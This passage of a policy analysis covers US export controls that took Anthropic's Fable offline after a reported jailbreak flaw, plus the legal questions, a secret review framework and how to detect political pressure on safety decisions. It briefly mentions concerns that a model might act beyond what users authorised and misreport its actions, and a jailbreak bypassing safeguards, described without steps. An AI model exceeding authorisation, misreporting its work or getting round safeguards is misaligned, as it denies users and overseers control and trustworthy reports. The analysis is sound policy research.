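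Anthropic's tests cover only the examples in Amazon's report, so they don't settle everything. On the first night, officials couldn't rule out that the same method would unlock something worse, and the warning had come from a company that knew the model well. But the government has published no evidence for Sacks's description of a cyber weapon, so Anthropic has the stronger technical argument based on what is public.

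Anthropic's conduct that Friday is harder to defend. A commentary in Lawfare argued that when officials raised Amazon's concerns, Anthropic "blew them off", and a source familiar with the government's thinking complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness". Anthropic could have paused Fable for a weekend while it checked the report. That would have been costly and perhaps unnecessary, but much less costly than 18 days offline.

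The two sides also disagree about the weeks before the launch. An official told Axios that the administration had asked Anthropic to delay the release and that the company had declined. A source close to Anthropic said the company had told the government about the 9 June date several times and heard no objection. Emails or meeting notes from those weeks could show which account is right.

Anthropic fixed the flaw by training a new classifier, a small AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding. That is a minor drawback if the government was right about the flaw, but if Anthropic was right, users got a slightly worse model that was hardly any safer.

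### What the export control chief told Congress

Jeffrey Kessler runs the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls for the Commerce Department. At a House hearing in July, he wouldn't confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Kessler said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). When asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, he said it was the job of CAISI, the government's testing body.

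According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the testers thought highly of safeguards that Commerce had treated as inadequate, which is awkward for the government. But this is Anthropic's summary, and safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one serious weakness. CAISI's dated findings would show whether anyone had finished an assessment before Lutnick sent the letter.

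Kessler also confirmed that the decision had not gone through an interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but he said "is informed" letters don't need their approval. An official can therefore block an export with fewer checks than it takes to approve one.

Two House Democrats and two House Republicans had asked for more than this on 18 June in a letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Their twelve questions included whether other public models had the same capability, when officials first raised concerns, whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when to restore access. Anyone reviewing a similar order could start with that list. Kessler's testimony covers who assessed the risk and whether other departments signed off, but not the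 standard the government applied.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Commerce can control exports of technology, but people who use Fable don't receive a copy of it. They send a prompt to a computer that Anthropic controls or rents, and get an answer back. The legal basis for the shutdown depends on whether that counts as an export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* goes through the provisions that Lutnick cited. One was 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, which lets Commerce require a licence when an item might go to military intelligence users from certain countries, including Russia and China. But Lutnick's letter covered all foreign nationals, so even a Canadian lawyer needed a licence. Lutnick also didn't explain in the letter how military intelligence would use the models.

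He also cited a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The House members suggested that the same section requires an interagency process and public notice first. Kessler's view that no interagency review was needed may be right for ordinary "is informed" letters, but it doesn't clearly answer the members' objection.

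Even if Commerce followed the right procedure, it still has to show that there was an export. Rozenshtein considers whether the model's weights, its answers, or access to the running model might qualify.

The weights are the easiest case, because they are the technology itself. Under the rule on deemed exports, 15 C.F.R. § 734.13(b), releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce could therefore plausibly restrict foreign employees who work directly with the weights. Ordinary users never receive the weights, so the rule wouldn't justify cutting off the public. Rozenshtein adds that restricting foreign employees might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

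Anthropic releases its models' answers to users, and those answers might count if they contain information necessary to develop or use something the regulations already control, such as software for cyberattacks. Ordinary answers from Fable, such as recipes, almost certainly wouldn't. But Lutnick imposed the requirement on the two models without saying which controlled items their answers would help anyone build.

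That leaves access to the running model, which the government needed to control to justify a ban on this scale. The government's best argument is based on distillation, which means sending a model huge numbers of questions and training a copy on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that foreign laboratories do this. If users can extract much of what makes the model valuable this way, Commerce can argue that giving them access amounts to releasing the technology.

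Commerce's rules make this argument difficult. Commerce explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. It has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. And the deemed export rule excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably shouldn't make a chatbot a deemed export.

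Congress seems to have read the law the same way. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Lawmakers sometimes pass bills to confirm a power that already exists, so the vote isn't conclusive, but it suggests that many of them thought existing law didn't cover remote use.

Anthropic also had a possible defence under 15 C.F.R. § 734.7, which exempts widely disseminated software, but this would be harder to use. Anthropic had made Fable widely available as a service but had never given the public the software, and it would need to rely on that same fact to show that access isn't an export.

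The government has no easy alternative under other laws. It might have put the models on its list of controlled items, but in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that added model weights to that list. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act covers a wider range of transactions, and the Treasury has used it to stop some cloud services to Russia. But that law protects "informational materials", which may include a chatbot's answers.

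Rozenshtein called the government's legal framework "facially plausible". Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce regularly sends "is informed" letters to chip companies, though never one this broad. The government has a decent argument about the model's weights but a weak one about ordinary users. Anthropic complied without seeking a court ruling.

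Legion, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June, filing *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* in the federal district court in Washington. It asked the judge to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and that Fable's answers were protected informational materials. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports Legion's claim that it had a contractual right to use Fable, which its platform relied on.

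A week later, Lutnick withdrew the controls. American courts generally don't decide disputes that have ended, so the government could ask the judge to dismiss the case. Legion could reply that Lutnick expressly kept the option of reimposing the controls. Little news of the case has appeared since June, and its current status is unclear.

### A request to OpenAI

The administration treated OpenAI differently. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), two White House offices asked the company to release GPT-5.6 at first only to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance.

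OpenAI agreed. On 26 June it launched a limited preview and said publicly that this was at the government's request. Altman called this "bad news" in a post quoted in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He said OpenAI had planned to give everyone access that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch, which followed that month. The White House denies having approved it.

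The request to restrict GPT-5.6 before launch did much less damage than the order that took Fable offline after its launch. Nobody had yet built a business on GPT-5.6, and its restricted stage lasted 12 days, while Fable was offline for 18. OpenAI could also tell users what was happening before they lost anything. It still objected, saying the government reviews weren't sustainable.

The request also weakens the theory that officials were simply persecuting Anthropic, because it shows they had security concerns about a model from OpenAI, a rival on much better terms with them. But they asked OpenAI in advance, while they gave Anthropic an ultimatum on a Friday after it had repeatedly told them its launch date. Hegseth, who had fought Anthropic over military use, publicly celebrated the export controls. His reaction gave people good reason to ask whether Lutnick shared his motive, though it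 doesn't prove that he did.

OpenAI's agreement doesn't show that the request was free of pressure. Commerce had shut down a competitor's models two weeks before OpenAI launched the preview, and Fable was still offline at the time of the launch.

In a written request, the officials could have named the risk, said how long they expected the restriction to last, and promised not to penalise a refusal. OpenAI could then have told its customers why the government wanted the restriction, not only that it had asked for one. The company could also have held the officials to what they had written if the restriction had lasted two months instead of 12 days.

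### A framework the public can't read

The administration finished the framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes some of its contents, based on accounts from people briefed at the White House.

| Subject | Executive order | Framework, according to Axios | Unclear to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks | What counts as state of the art, or as a risk |
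| Reviewers | NSA director decides which models are covered | Officials from across the administration | Who has the final say |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other partners | High-security storage, detailed access logs and limits on which employees can use the model | What happens if officials object |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose them together | No published list | The criteria, and whether foreign governments qualify |

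The framework leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. This is hard to justify on security grounds. Anthropic could switch Fable off within hours, but nobody can recall an open model once people have copied it, so reviewing open models before release would be especially useful. The administration may have wanted to protect open development or thought that the best open models weren't yet dangerous enough to include, but outsiders can't tell without seeing the framework's text.

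The secrecy also makes it harder for companies to take part. Semafor reported worries in the industry that firms the White House hadn't briefed might not opt in because they knew too little about the framework. Officials told companies they would hold a public event to promote it.

*Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported in early September that Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued several agencies for the records. The government soon handed over 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) judged in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". In early November, the White House's cyber office declined to produce key documents despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing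 Framework*.

### Was it still voluntary by November?

The framework was legally voluntary, since no statute required a developer to submit a model for review. Many companies with less advanced models were likely to fall outside it, and for them "voluntary" was accurate, or at least harmless.

That description stopped being accurate for Anthropic on 30 June. Cooperation on future releases was one of the company's commitments in Lutnick's letter, and he had reserved the right to reimpose the controls if it broke those commitments. Anthropic also promised to give the government early access to its most capable models and to provide staff to help with testing. The company may have been glad to do this, since it had worked with government testers for nearly two years, but it could no longer stop without risking another shutdown.

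Kessler extended the warning to other developers in July, when a congressman asked him whether the government could compel the next one to come forward. He replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the executive order. Few statements would be clearer under the American tests for coercion, because the official who administered the export controls was telling Congress what might happen to companies that refused. An administration official had already told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration.

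Critics from different political camps call the result a de facto licensing system. Adam Conner made this argument in an article for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and again in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026), so the two articles represent one person's opinion. He worries that a president could secretly favour one party with early access, or hold back a company's model to help a rival in which the president's family had invested. These abuses are hypothetical, and Conner accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, complained to Semafor about a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

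Calling the framework "licensing" slightly overstates it. Under a licensing law, a company would know what to submit, how long officials had to decide, where to appeal, and that going without a licence was illegal. By November, the most advanced developers had a strong reason to seek the government's approval but none of those protections, so "voluntary" was misleading for the few companies the framework mainly concerned. If a frontier developer skipped the review and suffered no consequences, that would be good evidence against this judgement.

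### The case for speed and secrecy

An "is informed" letter exists partly because some threats are too urgent for months of rulemaking. It is also confidential, which can be useful when attackers would learn from a public explanation what to try. At the July hearing, when a Republican asked Kessler about Congress examining his bureau's policies rather than funding more enforcement, he said he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security".

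There are good reasons to classify the benchmarks too. A company that knew the exact test could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a foreign government could learn which attacks worry American officials most. Developers also need to know that officials won't leak their trade secrets.

These arguments justify the government's quick action on 12 June better than its conduct before and after. The government had helped to test Fable in the weeks before its release, so it had time to agree with Anthropic on what would count as a serious flaw. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, said officials had done no preparatory work and hired none of the experts they needed. PYMNTS quotes him calling the outcome an "opaque, almost vibes-based system". Khan worked for the other party, but the sequence of calls that Friday fits his criticism fairly well.

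Secrecy also did some harm. Anthropic had to fix the flaw, so it needed the details more than anyone, but it says the government gave it none in either the 1 p.m. call or the letter. An official can send the company the evidence without making the jailbreak public.

The reasons for hiding the benchmarks don't apply to the whole framework, which the administration didn't classify. An official told The Next Web that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". That is true of many government documents, but it isn't a security reason to withhold this one. Publishing who makes the decision, how long it can take and how a company can object wouldn't help a hacker.

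### The request to pause cryptography research

The argument for secrecy is stronger when an AI model finds a weakness in the encryption that protects banks and governments. In early December 2026, The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research, according to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (2026). The NSA also wanted them to limit any further work to a small team that would coordinate with the agency. The companies had already told the government about weaknesses they had found.

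Anthropic and OpenAI replied publicly on 5 December in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, and that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They didn't announce a pause. This is some evidence that frontier companies can still turn down part of a request, at least when two of them answer together. The statement came too soon after the request to show whether they would face consequences for refusing.

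With Fable and GPT-5.6, officials wanted to control who could use a finished model. The NSA wanted the companies to stop looking for certain knowledge. That request is more intrusive, though the reason for it may be better. A published description of a weakness can give attackers most of what they need, and organisations can take years to replace their encryption. But the NSA also breaks other countries' codes, so it might want to keep some weaknesses secret for its own use, though there is no public evidence that this was its motive. The NSA's director decides which models the executive order covers, which gives both companies a reason to stay on good terms with the agency.

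The law would probably protect published cryptography research better than it protects a model release. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which also concerned export controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects encryption source code. The government can still restrict some protected speech for security reasons, but it would have to justify the restriction to a judge.

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research. She wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. If she is right, a pause at two American companies could leave defenders with less time to replace weak encryption before someone else finds the same flaws.

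## Checking whether pressure changed a safety decision

It is much easier to show that officials pressed AI companies hard in 2026 than to show that the pressure changed any particular safety decision. An investigator cannot observe what the company would have decided without the pressure, and so has to estimate it.

The company almost always knew what the official wanted, so it can't claim it didn't know. It usually had commercial reasons to do the same thing, since releasing a model early to please a minister also brings in revenue earlier. Companies also rarely publish their internal reasoning. The social media users in *Murthy* had much the same difficulty proving that government pressure had changed the platforms' decisions.

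Pressure may change what a company does or what it concludes about the risk. The limited launch of GPT-5.6 is good evidence that pressure changed what OpenAI did, because the company said it had planned a full release that day. But no public evidence shows that officials changed OpenAI's view of how dangerous the model was.

Investigators have four main ways to look for either effect. They can compare a company's safety framework before and after a dispute, compare companies that officials pressed with companies they left alone, read internal records that come out in lawsuits, and ask the staff.

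### What good evidence looks like

Economists have made more progress with central banks, because presidents often want lower interest rates than central bankers think wise. In *Estimating the Effects of Political Pressure on the Fed* (2024), Thomas Drechsel used archives to document personal contacts between American presidents and Federal Reserve officials from 1933 to 2016. Richard Nixon had 160 and Bill Clinton had 6.

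A president may also call the Fed chair about a banking crisis, so counting contacts isn't enough to measure pressure. Drechsel separated pressure from other reasons for contact in a statistical model of the economy by using a period when the purpose of the contacts is well documented. Before the 1972 election, Nixon pressed the Fed's chair, Arthur Burns, for easier money, and White House recordings captured some of the conversations. Drechsel estimated that half as much pressure as Nixon applied, kept up for six months, raises the price level by roughly 8%, with little clear effect on economic activity.

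*Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Francesco Bianchi and colleagues, 2023) measured how the price of contracts used to bet on future interest rates moved in a short window around each of President Trump's tweets criticising the Fed. Other news was unlikely to arrive in the same few minutes, so the tweet probably caused any movement. On average, traders lowered their forecast of interest rates by a small but statistically significant amount. This is good evidence that traders expected the Fed to give way. The paper also argues that the tweets affected actual policy, which requires stronger assumptions.

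Both studies rely on conditions that don't hold for AI companies. The Fed makes the same kind of decision several times a year and publishes the result as a number, while an AI company makes a few major release decisions a year, each about a different model. No market price reflects how honest a risk assessment is. Presidents nearly always push the Fed in one direction, but officials may want an AI model released sooner or held back.

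The size of the effect on the Fed therefore can't be used to estimate the size of the effect on AI companies. The methods are still a useful standard. An investigator should look for dated contacts, independent evidence of what the official wanted, and an outcome recorded before and after the contacts.

### Anthropic's new rules on the day of the ultimatum

On 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum over military use of Claude, and the company released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped the company's commitment to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The timing was suspicious. A CNN report carried by CP24 (2026) said it was not clear that the two events were related. In another version of the story, Duffy and Eadicicco reported being told that the policy change was unrelated to the Pentagon talks.

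*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of the old and new texts. Zhu found 86 changes that affected Anthropic's commitments. Of these, 56 weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document; 4 strengthened one; and 26 added something new. Anthropic published a long explanation, but it didn't clearly identify 58 of the changes and gave no sign of 27. One of the 27 removed a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

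GovAI's comparison is somewhat more favorable to Anthropic. GovAI noted that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards and weakened only its promises about future ones. The old policy also let the company lower its safeguards if competitors didn't match them.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. It often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Some of the safeguards it had promised for more capable models were very hard for a company to achieve alone. And it faced "an anti-regulatory political climate", which made it unlikely that governments would require the same of everyone. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

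Anthropic's version history for the policy suggests another motive for loosening it, unrelated to Hegseth. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, the company said it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing it would have required the company to explain in writing how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing the wrong goals. Version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a higher one and dropped the requirement, though Anthropic had already begun publishing reports on sabotage risk as a partial substitute.

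The best argument against a link with the ultimatum is that the rewrite gave Hegseth nothing he had asked for. His demand concerned contract terms, and *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Anthropic refused it two days later. A company trying to appease the Pentagon would be unlikely to loosen a different document and then publicly reject the demand itself.

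Anthropic said that political conditions influenced the policy in a broader sense. It cited officials' failure to regulate, which reduced the value of acting alone, and did not describe a request from any official. That failure is a legitimate reason to change a commitment, provided the company still reports the risk honestly.

Version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect in April, let Anthropic's outside trust request external reviews of the company's Risk Reports, so Anthropic didn't keep loosening the policy as the dispute went on. The relevant version for studying the export controls on Fable is 3.4, which Anthropic dates to 8 July, a week after the model returned.

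### OpenAI's changes before and after the disputes

OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, before the 2026 disputes began. The new version added the exception for rivals' releases. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium risk". OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gave other reasons for the update, including a sharper focus on the most important risks and clearer guidance for staff.

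OpenAI (2026) attributed its Frontier Governance Framework to new legal requirements, which are among the few reasons for a change that outsiders can easily check.

The changes in August 2026 were stricter. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the Hugging Face breach and Astra's hacking abilities as the reasons for them. OpenAI required stronger isolation for code that models write. If its monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI told reporters that the measures were not simply a reaction to the breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

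OpenAI says it first paused some of its research immediately after the breach, so the breach explains the start of the changes better than pressure from officials does. Officials were also pushing for caution at the time, and they may have affected how far OpenAI went and how much it announced. State attorneys general had written to OpenAI about the breach, and the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) described growing efforts in Congress to pass an "AI Kill Switch" bill.

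### Comparing companies

Comparing Anthropic with other companies helps show whether its February rewrite was unusual. Zhu traced 710 commitments across seven developers. The last column of this table is the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened, removed or relocated them.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Share weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
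| Anthropic, 2023 to October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 82% |
| OpenAI, 2023 to April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 94% |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 71% |
| Anthropic, May 2025 to February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 93% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 24 | 10 | 10 | 71% |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 69% |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 46% |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 38% |

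Anthropic's February rewrite weakened a larger share of its commitments than any other 2026 revision in the table. But OpenAI's 2025 revision weakened almost the same share with no comparable public dispute, and Anthropic's 2024 revision came close. Companies tend to loosen their frameworks when they rewrite them, with or without an ultimatum. In *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety blames growing profit incentives.

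These counts weight every change equally, so dropping a promise to pause counts the same as narrowing a reporting duty. Zhu also used Anthropic's Claude models for much of the coding, and no second person independently checked the results. Zhu draws no conclusions about motive.

A bigger problem is that there is no proper control group. The Pentagon was also asking OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept all lawful uses. According to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), all three had already agreed to lift, for their Pentagon work, the guardrails that apply to ordinary users. Yet the next revision of Google DeepMind's framework strengthened more commitments than it weakened. So a company can give way in a contract while its public framework gets stricter, and a researcher who reads only frameworks will miss the concession.

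### Internal records and staff testimony

Lawsuits can produce better evidence, though not always about the company's decisions. The Anthropic case brought out Emil Michael's memo and emails, which showed what officials were thinking. They didn't show whether the threats had affected Anthropic's own risk assessments, because nobody in the case needed to prove that. The most useful company records would be those written at the time, like the Lloyd's board minutes in the NRA case. A company can often withhold legal advice, which may include the frankest discussion of a threat.

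Staff can explain what the documents leave out. Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he had been pushing for the change for about a year. If so, he started months before the Pentagon dispute. He also wrote that the rewrite was mainly meant to fix design flaws, and that the political situation it responded to wasn't new.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and was defending his own project, so a dated draft from the summer of 2025 would be stronger evidence. But he also made admissions that didn't help the company, writing that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had firmly bound itself to pause, and that the old policy put "distortive pressures" on its risk assessments. According to GovAI, declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not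 to declare it. A risk assessment can therefore be distorted without any official's involvement.

Executives may also change their account when the government changes. In August 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote to a congressional committee that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressured his company over COVID posts. He said he regretted not objecting more openly, but that the decisions to remove posts had been Meta's own. The committee's Republican chairman was investigating the administration, and an election was approaching. The letter is decent evidence that the pressure occurred, but it doesn't show whether Meta would have acted differently without it.

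### What happened to the 2023 promises

The White House commitments of 2023 are an earlier test of whether companies do what officials ask without being ordered to. The Biden administration persuaded 15 companies to make eight voluntary promises about testing, security and openness, and Apple joined in 2024.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for an indicator only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

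The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with about 45% for the eight that signed in the second round. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that promise as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% is consistent with those eleven zeros and a top score of no more than two thirds, which together limit the average to 21%.

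These scores depend on what companies disclose as much as on what they do, since a company may guard its weights carefully and say nothing about it. Some points were also too easy to earn. For example, companies that make no images or audio automatically met the promise to watermark them.

More importantly, the study has no baseline, so it can't show whether OpenAI tested its models because it had promised the White House it would, or made the promise because it was already testing them. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fitted the promises better. A score from before July 2023 would have helped separate the two explanations.

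Later audits found similar weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) notes that eight of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks had not done so. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks that did exist. A company that copied every best practice of its peers would have scored 54%, triple the median. They also found many promises too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), there are still no standardised external audits.

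### Why a company might comply without an order

Companies may still give way to officials who have no power to compel them. In a simple model, a company complies when the burden of complying is less than the sum of the expected damage from punishment (its probability times its severity) and whatever the company gains from officials' goodwill.

A company that deals with the government repeatedly has more to lose by refusing a request. An official who can't block this release may decide on next year's contract or export licence, so a refusal today could affect several later decisions. Punishing one company also makes its rivals think they are more likely to be punished. If OpenAI has just watched the Commerce Department shut down Anthropic's models, Washington doesn't have to threaten OpenAI.

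Heath argues that leading developers may also prefer informal rules based on officials' discretion, as long as they expect to influence them. They can become "trusted partners" and shape the rules, while smaller competitors struggle to get in. They may also have softened those rules beforehand. Heath cites reports that the government cut its planned review period from 90 days to 30, and that this was critical in reassuring a sceptical industry. The newsletter *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* says that Zuckerberg and Elon Musk spoke to Trump before he cancelled the signing of an earlier version of the order. If companies helped to write a request, their agreement to it is weak evidence that officials pressured them.

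Criticism can also affect developers through their customers. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) models a market in which the press is the only check on developers. Let b be what a developer earns when someone adopts its product, c the extra cost of making the product safe, and q the chance that a news outlet correctly reports whether it is safe. If all users follow the outlet, a safe developer earns qb − c on average and an unsafe one earns (1 − q)b, so safety is more profitable only if c is less than (2q − 1)b. That limit is 80% of b when the outlet is right 90% of the time, 20% when it is right 60% of the time, and zero when it is only guessing.

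The model is about the press, but the same reasoning applies to ministers who criticise companies in public. If outsiders can't tell which safeguards work, public criticism mostly rewards companies for looking safe.

The refusals of 2026 test these theories. Anthropic turned down Hegseth even though he could do it serious damage. The simple model can explain this if giving way would have hurt Anthropic even more, and Axios did report unease among its engineers about working with the Pentagon. But the model can explain any refusal that way unless someone estimates the harm from each choice beforehand.

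The theory about making an example of a rival is easier to test, but the evidence is mixed. Nearly two weeks before the ban on Anthropic, a Pentagon official told Axios that one of the other three companies had agreed to allow all lawful uses and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic. The official had an interest in making Anthropic look isolated, but if the claim was true, the other companies began cooperating before anyone had been punished. OpenAI's agreement to restrict GPT-5.6 while Fable was offline fits the theory better.

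Later refusals fit less well with the idea that a rival's example encourages companies to comply. Anthropic had already been punished once before June, when it kept Fable running past the government's deadline and waited for a written order. In December, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI announced the pause in cryptography research that the National Security Agency had reportedly requested. A rival's example probably does have this effect, but not reliably enough for an investigator to assume it in a particular case.

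### The delays of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, companies held back models with no known order to do so and against the president's stated views. On 14 September, Trump phoned Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang during a public event and called warnings about AI taking over "a hoax", according to Business Times' *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse for Months* (2026).

Two weeks later, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, including whether the model did only what users had authorised and accurately reported what it had done. *OpenAI delays release of latest artificial intelligence model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) linked the decision to a wider industry push to slow down until safety measures caught up. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, but said "we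 need a way to determine how these decisions were made".

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Ortutay (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no specific incident had prompted the delay, and that Amodei would extend it if he wasn't satisfied with progress by January.

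Both would have pressed ahead if companies simply did what the president seemed to want, so the delays are evidence against the crudest version of the theory. But a company may care more about the administration's actions than about what the president says on the phone. The Commerce Department had shut down Anthropic's models in June, the Federal Trade Commission was investigating safety incidents, and news of the Astra delay came on the day technology leaders signed a self-regulation accord at the White House. OpenAI had good reasons to avoid another incident even if no official asked it to wait.

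The companies were also influencing each other. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said in September that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Caution may not have cost much, either. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. The rise may have had other causes, but it makes it harder to argue that the delay sacrificed shareholders' interests.

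Zuckerberg rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that customers won't want agents that act against them, and that the threat of lawsuits gives companies another reason to be careful. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its personal agent, Muse, for several months to work on safety and security, and hadn't asked anyone else to delay theirs.

Meta also delayed a product, even though Zuckerberg did not want to be seen joining a slowdown, so ordinary engineering problems can evidently cause a delay of months. A delay, even a well-timed one, is therefore not enough to show that officials were behind it. On the public evidence, the Astra and Anthropic delays look like the companies' own decisions, made while they were worried about both accidents and governments.

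### Signs of a bent decision

An investigator can look for the following signs. Each has an innocent explanation that the right document could confirm.

| Sign | What would count against it | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| The company lowered its risk rating after an official called, without a new test | New intelligence, or an error that staff had already found | Test logs and drafts of the risk report |
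| The company removed a rule shortly before the rule would have blocked a release | Drafts from before the pressure began | Document histories |
| The change closely matches the official's request | The company left the main demand unmet | Letters, meeting notes and the final text |
| The chief executive overruled the safety panel without giving a reason | A written reason based on benefits or a legal order | The panel's recommendation and the reply |
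| The company didn't announce the change | It announces other changes of the same kind just as poorly | Marked-up versions of the framework |
| Staff who objected were moved off the work | They had asked to move, or the company moved others too | Personnel records and interviews |
| The company treated a similar model differently when no official was watching | The models did differently in tests | Earlier release decisions |

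Some of these signs are much stronger evidence than others. Zhu found that companies failed to clearly announce 70% of weakened commitments, but also 52% of strengthened ones, so the lack of a clear announcement is common even when a company has nothing to hide. Lowering a risk rating without a new test should be much rarer in an honest process.

One dated test log can be stronger evidence than a long list of suspicious coincidences. Suppose, for illustration, that an investigator starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that pressure distorted an assessment. Evidence that is only 1.2 times as likely in a distorted process as in an honest one raises that to about 12%. Evidence that is eight times as likely raises it to 47%.

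## Setting rules for contact before the next dispute

Investigators have to search for old emails and test logs partly because officials and AI companies seldom agree in advance how to deal with each other. Both could adopt written procedures now, without new legislation. These should cover any request to change an investment, a release or a safeguard, but not technical warnings, because an agency that learns someone is stealing a model needs to call the company right away.

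### What an official should do

1. State the public ground. The official names a harm or benefit, precisely enough that someone could test the claim. This makes it harder to act on a grudge, since a grudge rarely comes with a testable harm. The cost is time, and some embarrassment if the official names the wrong harm and has to correct it.
2. Identify the power. The official cites the statute, or tells the company that it may refuse. Otherwise the company has to guess which of the government's powers might follow. Ministers lose leverage this way, because a company that knows it can refuse will sometimes do so.
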